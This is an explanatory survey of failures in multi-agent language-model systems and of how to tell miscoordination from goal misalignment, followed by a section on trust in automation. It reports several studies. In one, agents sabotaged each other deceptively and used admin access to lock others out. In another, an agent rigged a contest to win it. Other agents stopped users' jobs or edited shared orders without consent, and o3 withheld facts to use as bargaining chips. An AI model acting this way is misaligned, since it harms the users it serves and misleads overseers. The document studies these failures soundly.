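Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, even though those systems will soon meet one another. One line of reasoning would justify the practice:

1. Every agent pursues what its own principal wants.
2. If every agent pursues what its own principal wants, the agents together produce a good result for those principals.
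3. Therefore, the system serves its users.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false. Both agents in the shared-budget example fully satisfy the first premise, and their users still end up with 2 each. Hammond and colleagues make the more general point that aligning agents with different people doesn't prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. The second premise would be true if all the principals wanted the same outcome and the agents coordinated well.

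The first premise is also harder to establish than it looks. Anthropic studied AI organisations, a consultancy and a software team, whose agents had different roles but a common goal. It found that their solutions were more effective but less ethical than those of a single agent. A developer who had tested only the single agent would not have known this.

The two agents in the budget example are arguably not well aligned with their users. Most people don't want their agent to wreck a colleague's experiment for a small gain, and an agent that understood its user would take this into account. Suppose each agent adds a fraction w of the other user's result to its own user's. If the other agent holds back, holding back is worth 4 + 4w and grabbing 5 + w. If the other agent grabs, holding back is worth 1 + 5w and grabbing 2 + 2w. In both cases holding back is better once w exceeds one third, so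 each agent needs to give the other user's result only slightly more than a third of the weight it gives its own user's.

This objection shows that the bad outcome is avoidable, but it saves the conclusion by making the first premise much more demanding. Each agent now has to serve its user and also give some weight to strangers. Somebody has to decide how much, and users may disagree. If one agent gives strangers a weight of w = 0.5 and the other uses w = 0, the first holds back, the second grabs, and the considerate agent's user gets 1. A user who notices this has a reason to switch to a more selfish agent, so considerate agents may lose customers unless penalties or rules protect them.

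To be considerate, an agent also has to know roughly how large another user's loss is, so that it can weigh it. The book-trading agents made many mistakes about the tastes of the people they had just talked to, and an agent usually knows much less about the users it doesn't serve.

Hammond and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of training agents to lose dispositions that contribute to conflict, such as vengefulness or a tendency to see every gain for someone else as a loss.

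### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested what agents do when no outcome can satisfy all of their instructions, basing the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. It told three copies of one model to rewrite the server code of the same application, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

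An agent in this position finds that someone keeps replacing its work. Each agent was just following a different instruction, but with every model tested, agents quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another while protecting their own changes, and the sabotage became more aggressive and deceptive as the runs went on.

A run could end by force, with one agent locking the others out, or by what Anthropic calls passivity, with all but one agent giving up. The agents could also all agree to a truce, or the conflict could continue until time ran out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

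Agents that reached a truce had usually recognised that the other agents had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. In many of these runs, they apologised in writing, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models don't necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action faster.

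A truce between agents does not guarantee that users get what they wanted. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. When it won, the losers gracefully gave up the project and abandoned their own users' instructions. This was better than sabotage, but two of the three agents had made a decision that their users might have wanted to make themselves.

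No agent was to blame for the incompatible instructions in this experiment, but the sabotage was a separate failure. A person who asks for a program in Rust almost certainly doesn't want colleagues locked out of a shared machine, so an agent that locks them out isn't serving even its own principal well. At least some of the agents had full administrative control of the machine, and narrower permissions would have left them fewer ways to sabotage each other.

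### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Users can also compete for something without flatly contradicting each other. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied requests that partly conflict but leave room for a sensible compromise. They built 77 scenarios with simulated users in four settings:

- Researchers share an overnight budget of tokens for running AI jobs.
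- Programmers share the machines that must test each change before a release deadline.
- Patients share the calendar of a fully booked clinic.
- Groups share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip.

In each scenario, the study compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, with a team in which every user has a separate agent. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. The study covered up to five models per setting, usually with 20 runs per scenario.

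| Setting | Measure | Coordinator (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Team with messages (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Release deadline | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

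In the group bookings, one user in each scenario made a particular request, and the coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams. Teams without messages rarely fulfilled it. In the token-budget setting, teams without messages achieved 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Unlike a team, the coordinator has everyone's information and makes all the decisions. Comparing the two therefore shows how much users lose by having separate agents, but not how much of that loss comes from conflicting goals rather than scattered information. A coordinator is also not always realistic, since people from rival firms, for example, may not want to share their plans with a common agent.

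### What went wrong in the teams

In one token-budget scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that would use 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs her 40 jobs for a launch decision on Monday, while Rosa's project would take 90 million tokens but can wait until Friday. A sensible plan would put Nadia first and postpone Rosa's work. But every job starts automatically within about 25 minutes, so an agent that does nothing in effect takes a share of the budget for its user.

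As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Large teams also used more of the budget on jobs that never finished, and this was the factor most closely associated with their lower scores.

Other agents interfered too much, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. Agents built on the GPT models and on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Stopping an unimportant job frees tokens for an important one, which benefits the group, but the person who wanted the job has no say in losing it. A model that scores well on group results may therefore give individual users the most reason to complain.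 These counts depend on another language model's judgement of consent, which Paliskara and colleagues did not check against human judgement.

In the release setting, every agent had instructions in its notes to get the most valuable set of changes in and let the least critical one slip. Yet the teams released the more valuable change first in only 19% to 49% of pairs, compared with about half for a random order. The coordinator did so in 97% to 100% of pairs.

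The clinic results depended heavily on how information arrived. In some scenarios, each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call. In others, the facts came in over two to five calls, sometimes from a relative. There were 17 to 52 callers, each with a separate agent, so facts about one patient could end up with several agents.

| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team | Facts in several calls: coordinator | Facts in several calls: team |
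|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Scattering the facts widened the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol from 4 points to about 36. Opus 5's gap was about the same either way, so missing information does not explain most of its losses. In 80% of the cases where it failed a patient when facts were scattered, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. Its agents often booked an urgent patient on a later day because they would not displace a routine appointment, although the clinic's rules allowed it. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list or self-care advice.

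Opus 5's reluctance could reflect consideration for the routine patient who already had the slot. If so, it was misplaced, because that patient could have moved to another day with little harm and the urgent patient could not. Direct messages did not help Opus 5 teams, which succeeded 69.5% of the time with them and 81.0% without them, though all the agents could still read shared patient notes.

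The group bookings show how a request can fail at a single handoff, even when no one paraphrases it. In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner on a $92 budget. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note saying he doesn't want the team to spend its budget on expensive certified gluten-free dishes and that two plain gluten-free sides will do. Following the note brings the order to $91.90. Across all 25 booking scenarios and four models, the agent placing the final order had been sent the crucial request in 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order. But the request reached the agent's context before it ordered in only 47% to 67% of those runs, because messages waited until the agent finished what it was doing. The order met the request in 56% to 68% of runs when the request arrived in time, and in 19% to 36% when it didn't.

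So even agents that could see the request often failed to follow it. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, agents also edited a shared order at least once against a user's stated wish, for example by adding a dish the user had declined. In more than half of the runs with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, agents made claims about a person that their information did not support, according to a Claude model that served as judge. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that these edits or claims caused the poor results.

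### Fixes that worked in one setting and not another

In the token-budget setting, the most effective change was to add a lead agent that had no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in another it could only advise. Both versions beat the leaderless team at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible value. A lead instructed to rank jobs strictly by value also outperformed the coordinator in groups of four and eight users. This advantage may come from a difference in wording, since the lead was told to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

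In the hardest release scenario, adding a lead without further guidance lowered the team's score from 65% to 38% with Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% with Sonnet 5. The agents needed an agreed order of priority. When all the Opus 5 agents knew the release manager's order, they scored 97% without a lead, but only 45% with a lead that also knew the order. The score with a lead rose to 95% when Paliskara and colleagues had the lead drop the last change from the release in its first message. These variants ran only about five times per scenario, so the exact figures could easily shift.

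At the clinic, more specific instructions prevented most of the failures. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to send an urgent patient away without a same-day appointment, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. Both improved rates are well above the coordinator's, but the coordinator might also have improved if it had received these instructions. The size of the gain suggests that much of the clinic failure came from unclear priorities and poor follow-through rather than from conflicts between patients' interests.

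For the group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran only the episodes in which teams had failed. With nothing changed, teams honoured the request in 45.5% of reruns with Opus 5 and 30.3% with Sonnet 5, so much of the original failure was due to chance. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference. Having the ordering system reject an order until the agent had read its waiting messages raised the rates to 73.1% and 62.3%. Adding notes to each item and requiring every user's agent to approve that user's part raised them to 78.9% and 72.0%, though the difference from the simpler check may be due to chance.

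Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios, all except the three about releases, as a benchmark called MAMUBench. It is expensive to use because one pass through the scenarios with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

Most of the successful fixes depended on someone with authority over all the agents. A manager has to appoint the lead or set the order of release, and a clinic has to write the instructions that every agent follows. Agents that belong to strangers may have no such person above them, and Paliskara and colleagues caution that shared workspaces may lack a lead or common guidance. The rule about unread messages is easier to apply to such agents, because the company that runs the ordering service can enforce it on every agent, regardless of its owner or model.

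## Telling the two failures apart

Suppose a budget agent cancels a user's hotel next to a client's office and books a cheaper one an hour away. The booking record looks the same whether the agent lacked the user's meeting schedule or had it and put the saving first. If it lacked the schedule, the agents miscoordinated, and one message from the calendar agent would have prevented the change. If it had the schedule, its goal was misaligned. The message would have made no difference, and somebody has to change the agent's target or remove its permission to cancel bookings.

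Yadav and colleagues found some evidence that different causes need different remedies. They tested three fixes in an experiment where ten agents had to send one another facts. The first was a routine that told agents to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit finished tasks at once. The second paid an agent a bonus worth 10% of a task for each fact it sent. The third hid some information from the agents, including how much revenue the others had earned. GPT-4.1 mini, which was poor at requesting facts and submitting tasks, completed 64% more tasks with the routine and 20% more with the bonus. o3 could request and submit almost perfectly but withheld facts, and it completed 83% more with the routine and 191% more with the bonus. The pattern has exceptions. GPT-5 mini also withheld facts, but the routine helped it more than the bonus did. GPT-4.1 mini improved most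 with the third fix, completing 114% more tasks.

### The full-information test

One way to tell miscoordination from goal misalignment is to ask whether the failure would remain if all the agents had the same information and could communicate freely. If it would, there is reason to suspect their goals, because competent agents that share a goal would reach the best joint result under those conditions. The test doesn't prove that the goals are misaligned, since the agents may instead not be competent enough to find that result.

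To run the test, an engineer could restore the system to a point before the failure, give each agent the others' notes, open a channel between them and let them continue. Agents built on language models can act differently each time, so the test takes many runs. If the budget agent rebooks in nine of ten ordinary runs but only one of ten with the added information, missing information explains most of the failure. If it rebooks in nine of ten either way, the engineer should look at its instructions.

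The agents have to keep their separate instructions during the test. Giving all the facts to a single agent is easier, but it also replaces several goals with one, so a better result could come from either the pooled facts or the single goal. Anthropic used a single agent with all the facts as a baseline in its hidden-profile trial, which was a fair comparison because the four members of each group already had the same task.

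An engineer can also remove information and see whether a failure appears. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes a system in which several agents plan a trip in parallel and a shared record keeps their choices consistent. Without the record, the rate of duplicate restaurants rose from 7.7% to 34.1%. This suggests miscoordination, but the record also locked choices that agents had already made, so it would have blocked deliberate duplicates as well as accidental ones.

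### The travel bookings

In Scibelli and colleagues' imagined trip, the answer depends on the budget agent's instructions. If its job is to make the whole trip work, once it knows that the calendar depends on the first hotel, it will keep that hotel or warn the calendar agent before rebooking. If its job is only to cut costs, it will rebook as before. These two cases are the common-interest and conflict versions of the earlier payoff table, and the test separates them correctly.

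Pooling what the agents know can miss a mismatch between the agents and their user. Suppose all the agents settle on the cheaper hotel and plan the meetings around it, but the user cared most about staying near the client. If no agent knows this, pooling their knowledge won't reveal it, so the engineer also has to give them the user's preferences. If the agents then choose the nearby hotel, the system either never asked for the preference or lost it along the way. If they still choose the cheaper one, they are pursuing something the user didn't want.

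*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a related example. A contractor asks a chatbot for a two-night trip with a hotel near the venue, and the chatbot submits a form to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from the head office, which is usually true, and completes the booking. It would have booked the right trip if it had known who was travelling. The suggested remedy is a form with a separate field for each fact, such as the departure airport and cabin class, so that the booking agent stops and asks when a field is empty. This form would not restrain an agent that knew the user's wishes but chose only on price.

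### The flooded job queue

Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue with 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes this to near-identical agents making the same choice, and suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules.

Whether a forum would be enough depends on each agent's goal. Suppose ten agents can each send requests slowly (once a second) or fast (30 times a second). Each agent's share of the accepted jobs equals its share of the requests, and the total number of accepted jobs falls as the system becomes overloaded. The figures below are invented, except for the last total, which matches Anthropic's run.

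| Agents sending fast | Total jobs accepted | Jobs per fast agent | Jobs per slow agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | – | 100 |
| One | 900 | 692 | 23 |
| Nine | 130 | 14 | 0.5 |
| All ten | 117 | 12 | – |

An agent that cares only about its own jobs does better by sending fast, whether the other nine are slow (692 jobs instead of 100) or fast (12 instead of 0.5). It could understand the table, discuss it in a forum and still flood the system. Agents that want the highest total would slow down as soon as they understood the table, so a forum would be enough for them.

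Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether its agents had conflicting goals or only failed to coordinate. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, which suggests separate interests, but the agents also had no way to agree on anything better. Anthropic therefore warns that a forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and motivations. A cap on each agent's requests would work in either case, so it is the safer remedy when nobody knows the cause.

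### Agents that stay out of each other's files

In Anthropic's game-building trial, some teams avoided clashes because each agent kept to its own files. Their games were bad, though keeping to separate files isn't obviously a failure in itself.

The agents failed even though they already had a common forum and a shared code repository, which put them close to the conditions of the test. Taken at face value, this suggests that the problem was their goals. Each agent may have prioritized getting its own changes accepted over the game itself. But Anthropic offers a simpler explanation, that the models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction.

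Having one agent build the same game alone would help decide between these explanations. If its game were just as bad, the models would lack the ability, and neither better communication nor different goals would help much. If its game were clearly better, working as a group would be part of the problem, and it would be worth asking whether the agents were protecting their own work.

### Where the test gives no clear answer

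Even when agents are competent, their goals can be hard to identify. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, o3 withheld facts under conditions close to those of the test. It explicitly discussed withholding or bargaining in 39.3% of its private reasoning notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in none of theirs. In one note, o3 called a fact "a great bargaining chip".

This suggests that o3 was pursuing a different goal from the one in its instructions. However, Yadav and colleagues caution that such notes may be rationalisations of a choice rather than its cause. Sending a fact had no effect on the sender's revenue, so an agent that cared only about its own revenue would have been indifferent, and a small bonus or a clearer instruction could have changed its choice. The large gains from the bonus and the routine therefore don't show that o3 firmly wanted to hold the others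 back.

Sometimes one incident contains both failures. In Anthropic's test, agents had incompatible instructions from three users for one server. The agents often stopped fighting once they understood one another's orders, so better information would probably have prevented much of the sabotage. But it could not have satisfied all three users, because each wanted the server in a different language.

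Misunderstandings about the goal are also hard to classify. In VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026), an article sponsored by Cisco's Outshift unit, Outshift's head Vijoy Pandey describes a customer who needs software that can serve 100,000 users at the same time. A sales agent passes on only "100,000 users", and the engineering agents build for 100,000 users in total. Pandey calls this a failure of goal alignment, and the engineering agents did work towards the wrong target, but they would have built the right software if they had known what the customer meant. As the test would suggest, the remedy is to ask the customer, and changing the agents' incentives would not help.

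### What MAST means by "inter-agent misalignment"

The word "misalignment" causes similar confusion in research on how often these failures occur. Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced an influential list of failures, MAST, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They began with 150 traces (full records of a system's work) from five multi-agent systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six experts read them without a preset list of failures, labelled what went wrong, compared and merged their labels, and continued until they found nothing new in further traces. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this.

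Three annotators then tested the resulting definitions by labelling five traces independently, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions. They did this three times, with different traces each time, and arrived at 14 kinds of failure, or failure modes. Their final agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

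For example, if two people agree on 94% of labels and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.44/0.50, or 0.88. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only the agreement expected by chance.

That figure comes from three people who had discussed the definitions at length and labeled only 15 traces. Cemri and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model label the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its agreement with the human experts had a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and they had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported.

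MAST groups the 14 modes into three categories. System design issues, such as repeating finished steps or not knowing when to stop, made up 44% of the failures. Inter-agent misalignment made up 32%, and problems with task verification, such as stopping too early or checking the result badly, made up 24%. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama, none of them newer than early 2025, so these shares may be quite different for current systems.

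Six modes fall under inter-agent misalignment:

| Mode | Share of all failures | What happens | Does it involve different goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | An agent's action contradicts its own reasoning | No |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | The work drifts away from the intended objective | Possibly |
| Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | No |
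| Conversation reset | 2.2% | A dialogue restarts and may lose its progress | No |
| Ignored input | 1.9% | An agent disregards what another agent told it | Only if deliberate |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | An agent doesn't share something important | Only if deliberate |

None of these modes requires the agents to have different goals. Even if differences in goals caused every case of derailment, ignored input and withholding, they would account for about 10% of all failures and less than a third of this category. Many cases are probably lapses. In one example of withholding, an agent in charge of a phone service didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed, and the supervisor didn't request it. The logins kept failing, although both agents presumably shared the goal of logging in.

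VentureBeat nevertheless reported that the study attributed roughly a third of failures to "misaligned goals". This figure matches the share in the inter-agent misalignment category, so the article appears to have taken the category's name literally. A company that believed the claim might rewrite its agents' incentives when it needed clearer handoffs or better checks. Cemri and colleagues improved one software-writing system without giving its agents new goals. Its success rate rose by 9.4% when they specified the agents' roles more clearly and by 15.6% when they added a check against the overall objective.

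MAST can't provide a reliable count of goal misalignment, because some cases may be in other categories. For example, "Disobeying the task specification", which accounts for 11.8% of failures, is listed under system design. In one case, a user asked for a word game without a fixed list of words, and the system wrote one with a fixed list. The label doesn't show whether the agents were pursuing a different goal or just did the job badly.

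A later study of these traces, *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026), shows how varied the misalignment category is. Ishfaq and Melo looked for cases where one agent clearly failed to consider what another knew, believed or intended. Based on a sample of eight, they set aside 258 traces in which an agent worked with a tool that only ran code, since such a tool has no beliefs to track. Of 242 other traces labeled as misalignment, only 39 clearly showed this failure. In one, a supervisor worked with account passwords when the Spotify agent needed an access token.

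Some of the other 203 traces also contain such failures, but Ishfaq and Melo left them out because they lacked enough evidence for a clear question and answer. They wanted to use the questions to train agents to keep track of their partners, but their trial barely changed the model, so it doesn't show whether such training works.

### Debates in which every agent wants the right answer

Agents can fail often even when they have the same goal and can talk freely. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents, typically three, five or seven, that either debated questions in subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics or wrote code together. In most of the non-coding debates, the agents first answered independently, then saw one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own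 answers over several rounds.

Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. They used language models to build a list of errors and label the debates, and a debate could have several labels.

| Category | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 3,046 | 94.9% |
| Consensus and decision | 2,677 | 83.4% |
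| Coordination and organisation | 1,702 | 53.0% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 1,430 | 44.5% |
| Reasoning and understanding the task | 1,390 | 43.3% |
| Communication and deliberation | 456 | 14.2% |

The two most common categories concern what a group does after somebody makes a mistake. In one, agents agreed before checking the answer, and in the other, they kept to a wrong interpretation after another agent had corrected it. To check the list, three people described the errors in each of 200 failed debates without seeing the list, and 93.4% of those errors matched one of its specific labels.

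Of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were as common as in the failed debates. But premature agreement appeared in 20% of successful debates and 71% of failed ones, and a wrong interpretation persisted despite correction in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Part of the difference may come from the labelling, because the model that labelled the successful debates wasn't told how they had ended, while the labelling method for failed debates assumed a failure. Pitre and colleagues therefore rely only on the large gaps.

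VentureBeat reports a similar result from Outshift's own trials, where 75% of debates among five agents ended with all five agreeing on the wrong outcome after agents had backed away from their earlier positions.

These debates show the risk of applying the full-information test too mechanically. The agents failed even though they could read one another's arguments, but this does not mean they wanted different answers. Better information did help, since giving agents a way to retrieve evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. The remaining failures could come from poor reasoning or from giving too much weight to the majority, and neither requires a difference in goals.

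### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Before engineers can replay a failure with more information, they need to find where it began, which researchers call failure attribution. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If no single correction would have been enough, the decisive error is the action whose correction would have helped most.

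The usual test for methods that locate errors is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed traces in which annotators have marked the decisive error. The simplest method gives a language model the whole trace and asks for the faulty step. Other methods have the model check one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining trace contains the error. DCFA first asks a model to map which steps depended on which earlier ones and to propose a faulty step. For each nearby step on the map, it then estimates how much closer the final answer would be to the right one if that step were corrected.

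| Method | Short traces (average 9 steps) | Long traces (average 52 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole trace at once | 21% | 4% |
| Repeatedly choose a half | 25% | 8% |
| Check one step at a time | 28% | 13% |
| DCFA | 45% | 21% |

The figures show how often each method found the exact step, averaged over six models. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time on the short traces and 2% on the long ones, so DCFA is much better than chance but still wrong more often than right. The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones may do better. DCFA also uses the correct final answer, which test developers have but users of real systems usually don't.

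In one trace, three agents tried to find the missing character in a program. At step 8, a web-searching agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language. The lead agent passed them on at step 9 without checking them, and at step 12 an assistant made up a solution based on them. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12 because correcting either earlier step would have only partly solved the problem.

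Finding the decisive step doesn't show why the agent took it. In the travel example, that step is the budget agent's rebooking, the earliest action whose correction would save the trip. The agent may not have known about the meetings, or it may have been told to consider only the price. And if the fault was that nobody sent a warning, the trace has no step that records the omission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends recording what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. A record that the budget agent had assumed there were no meetings would point to miscoordination, while one that it had seen the meetings and ignored them would point to goal misalignment.

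### Predicting failures from a system's design

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) argues that MAST's list of past failures doesn't tell a designer which of its 14 modes are most likely in a new system, even if the designer knows how the agents will communicate and make decisions.

Cemri and colleagues found that failures differed between designs. With the same model and tasks, the MetaGPT system had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the system design and inter-agent misalignment categories, but 1.56 times as many in verification. They suggest that AppWorld, which has a central supervisor, often stopped too early because it had no fixed workflow to show when the job was complete. They offered such explanations after seeing the failures, and haven't shown that the same features would cause the same failures in other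 systems.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to make predictions in advance. They arranged agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 in five ways and had each group forecast the outcomes of 100 questions from a prediction market. The model, tools and prompt template stayed the same, so that differences would come from the arrangement and not from one group having better information. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score can be split into three parts:

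Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Two designs can therefore have the same total score even though one is overconfident and the other is too vague.

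Three of the five predictions about these weaknesses came out in the expected direction. If each had an even chance of being right, guessing would get at least three right half the time. The differences between pairs of designs were not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The predictions were also about errors in forecasts, which are only indirectly related to the failures on MAST's list.

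The comparisons by Pitre and colleagues are closer to what a designer needs, because each changed one feature and kept the questions the same. Adding a supervisor made groups switch back and forth between answers less often but did not reduce the overall failure rate. Groups of seven agents made reasoning errors less often than groups of three but more often overruled a minority that had the right answer, and their overall failure rate was about the same.

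## What it means to trust an automated system

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system when the user would lose something if it failed. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that justify this trust. Reliance is using what the system produces, with or without trust. A person who asks agents to plan a trip sees only the itinerary and has to decide whether to depend on it, without the full records an engineer could use to replay a failed run and try to work out why the agents went wrong.

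*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) offers a widely used definition from research on workplaces. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions because one expects them to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapts this idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Both definitions separate trust from the act of relying on something.

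### How trust, trustworthiness and reliance come apart

An employee who has to book every business trip through a team of agents, and expects them to make mistakes, relies on the system without trusting it. People also do this by choice. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) points out that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but adopt them anyway. The paper criticises studies that measure trust by how often programmers accept suggested code, because a programmer may accept it for other reasons, such as a deadline.

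A user can also trust a system without relying on it, for instance when setting it up would take longer than doing the job by hand.

People can trust an automated system more or less than it deserves. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Relying on automation that doesn't deserve it is called misuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Rejecting automation that would have helped is called disuse.

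Trust requires more than predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict the punishment, which makes them less willing to report bad news. A budget agent that always books the cheapest room is just as predictable, but a traveller who cares about location has good reason not to let it book without approval.

### What trust can rest on

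Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy:

- **Ability** is skill in a particular area. Someone who is excellent at finding flights may be hopeless at negotiating with a client.
- **Benevolence** is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- **Integrity** is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. A human travel agent might know every hotel in the city and never lie, but not particularly care whether the traveller sleeps well. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which matters most before they know much about the other party. They take a risk when their trust outweighs the danger they see in the situation, and the result changes their view of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity.

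Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose, and match them to the qualities that Mayer and colleagues named.

| Ground for trusting automation | Matching quality in a person | What a traveller would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: what the system does | Ability | Do its trips usually work? |
| Process: how it operates | Integrity | Are its methods suitable and acceptable? |
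| Purpose: why its designers built it | Benevolence | Was it built to serve travellers like me? |

Process corresponds only loosely to integrity. A booking system with a badly designed procedure has a process fault, but nobody would call it dishonest.

Users seldom have direct evidence on all three grounds, so they infer one from another. After twenty good trips, a traveller may conclude that the system has a sensible method and that its makers want travellers to be happy. Lee and See warn that trust resting on a single ground can be fragile. One bad trip undermines all of the traveller's conclusions if the good trips are the only evidence for them.

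### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A user who expects 99% of trips to succeed when only 90% do has too much trust, and one who expects 60% has too little. Researchers use "appropriate trust" for much the same idea, but *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) found no single agreed definition.

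A user's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong for particular tasks. Suppose half of a user's trips are simple and succeed 99% of the time, while the other half involve client meetings and succeed 81% of the time. A user who expects a 90% success rate for every trip is right on average but trusts the system too little with simple trips and too much with those that involve meetings. This user's trust has poor resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how strongly trust responds to differences in capability.

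Specificity concerns what the trust is attached to. When functional specificity is high, a user might trust the booking agent but not the calendar agent. When it is low, the user has one level of trust for the entire system, which later researchers call system-wide trust. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes over time, such as a drop in quality after a software update.

A user's trust can still be calibrated by luck. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers call trust well-grounded if it matches the other party's actual trustworthiness, and justified if it rests on good evidence. A user who guesses a system's success rate correctly has well-grounded trust without justification, while trust based on convincing but forged performance reports is justified but not well-grounded.

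### What each failure tells the user

Miscoordination is mainly evidence about performance and process. If the budget agent moves the hotel because nobody told it about the meetings, the user learns that the system sometimes produces bad trips and that its method of passing information is faulty, but learns nothing bad about its goals.

Goal misalignment is evidence about a system's purpose. If a budget agent knew about the meetings and still moved the hotel, it was working towards something the user didn't want. Misalignment can also raise doubts about integrity, as when agents with conflicting instructions secretly sabotaged one another's work in Anthropic's server experiment.

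This mapping is an inference, since Mayer and colleagues wrote about people in organisations, and Lee and See about automation such as autopilots. It also fits Lee and See's categories imperfectly, because they place integrity under process, where miscoordination also belongs. Deception and a missed message are both faults in how a system operates, but a user would probably react to them very differently.

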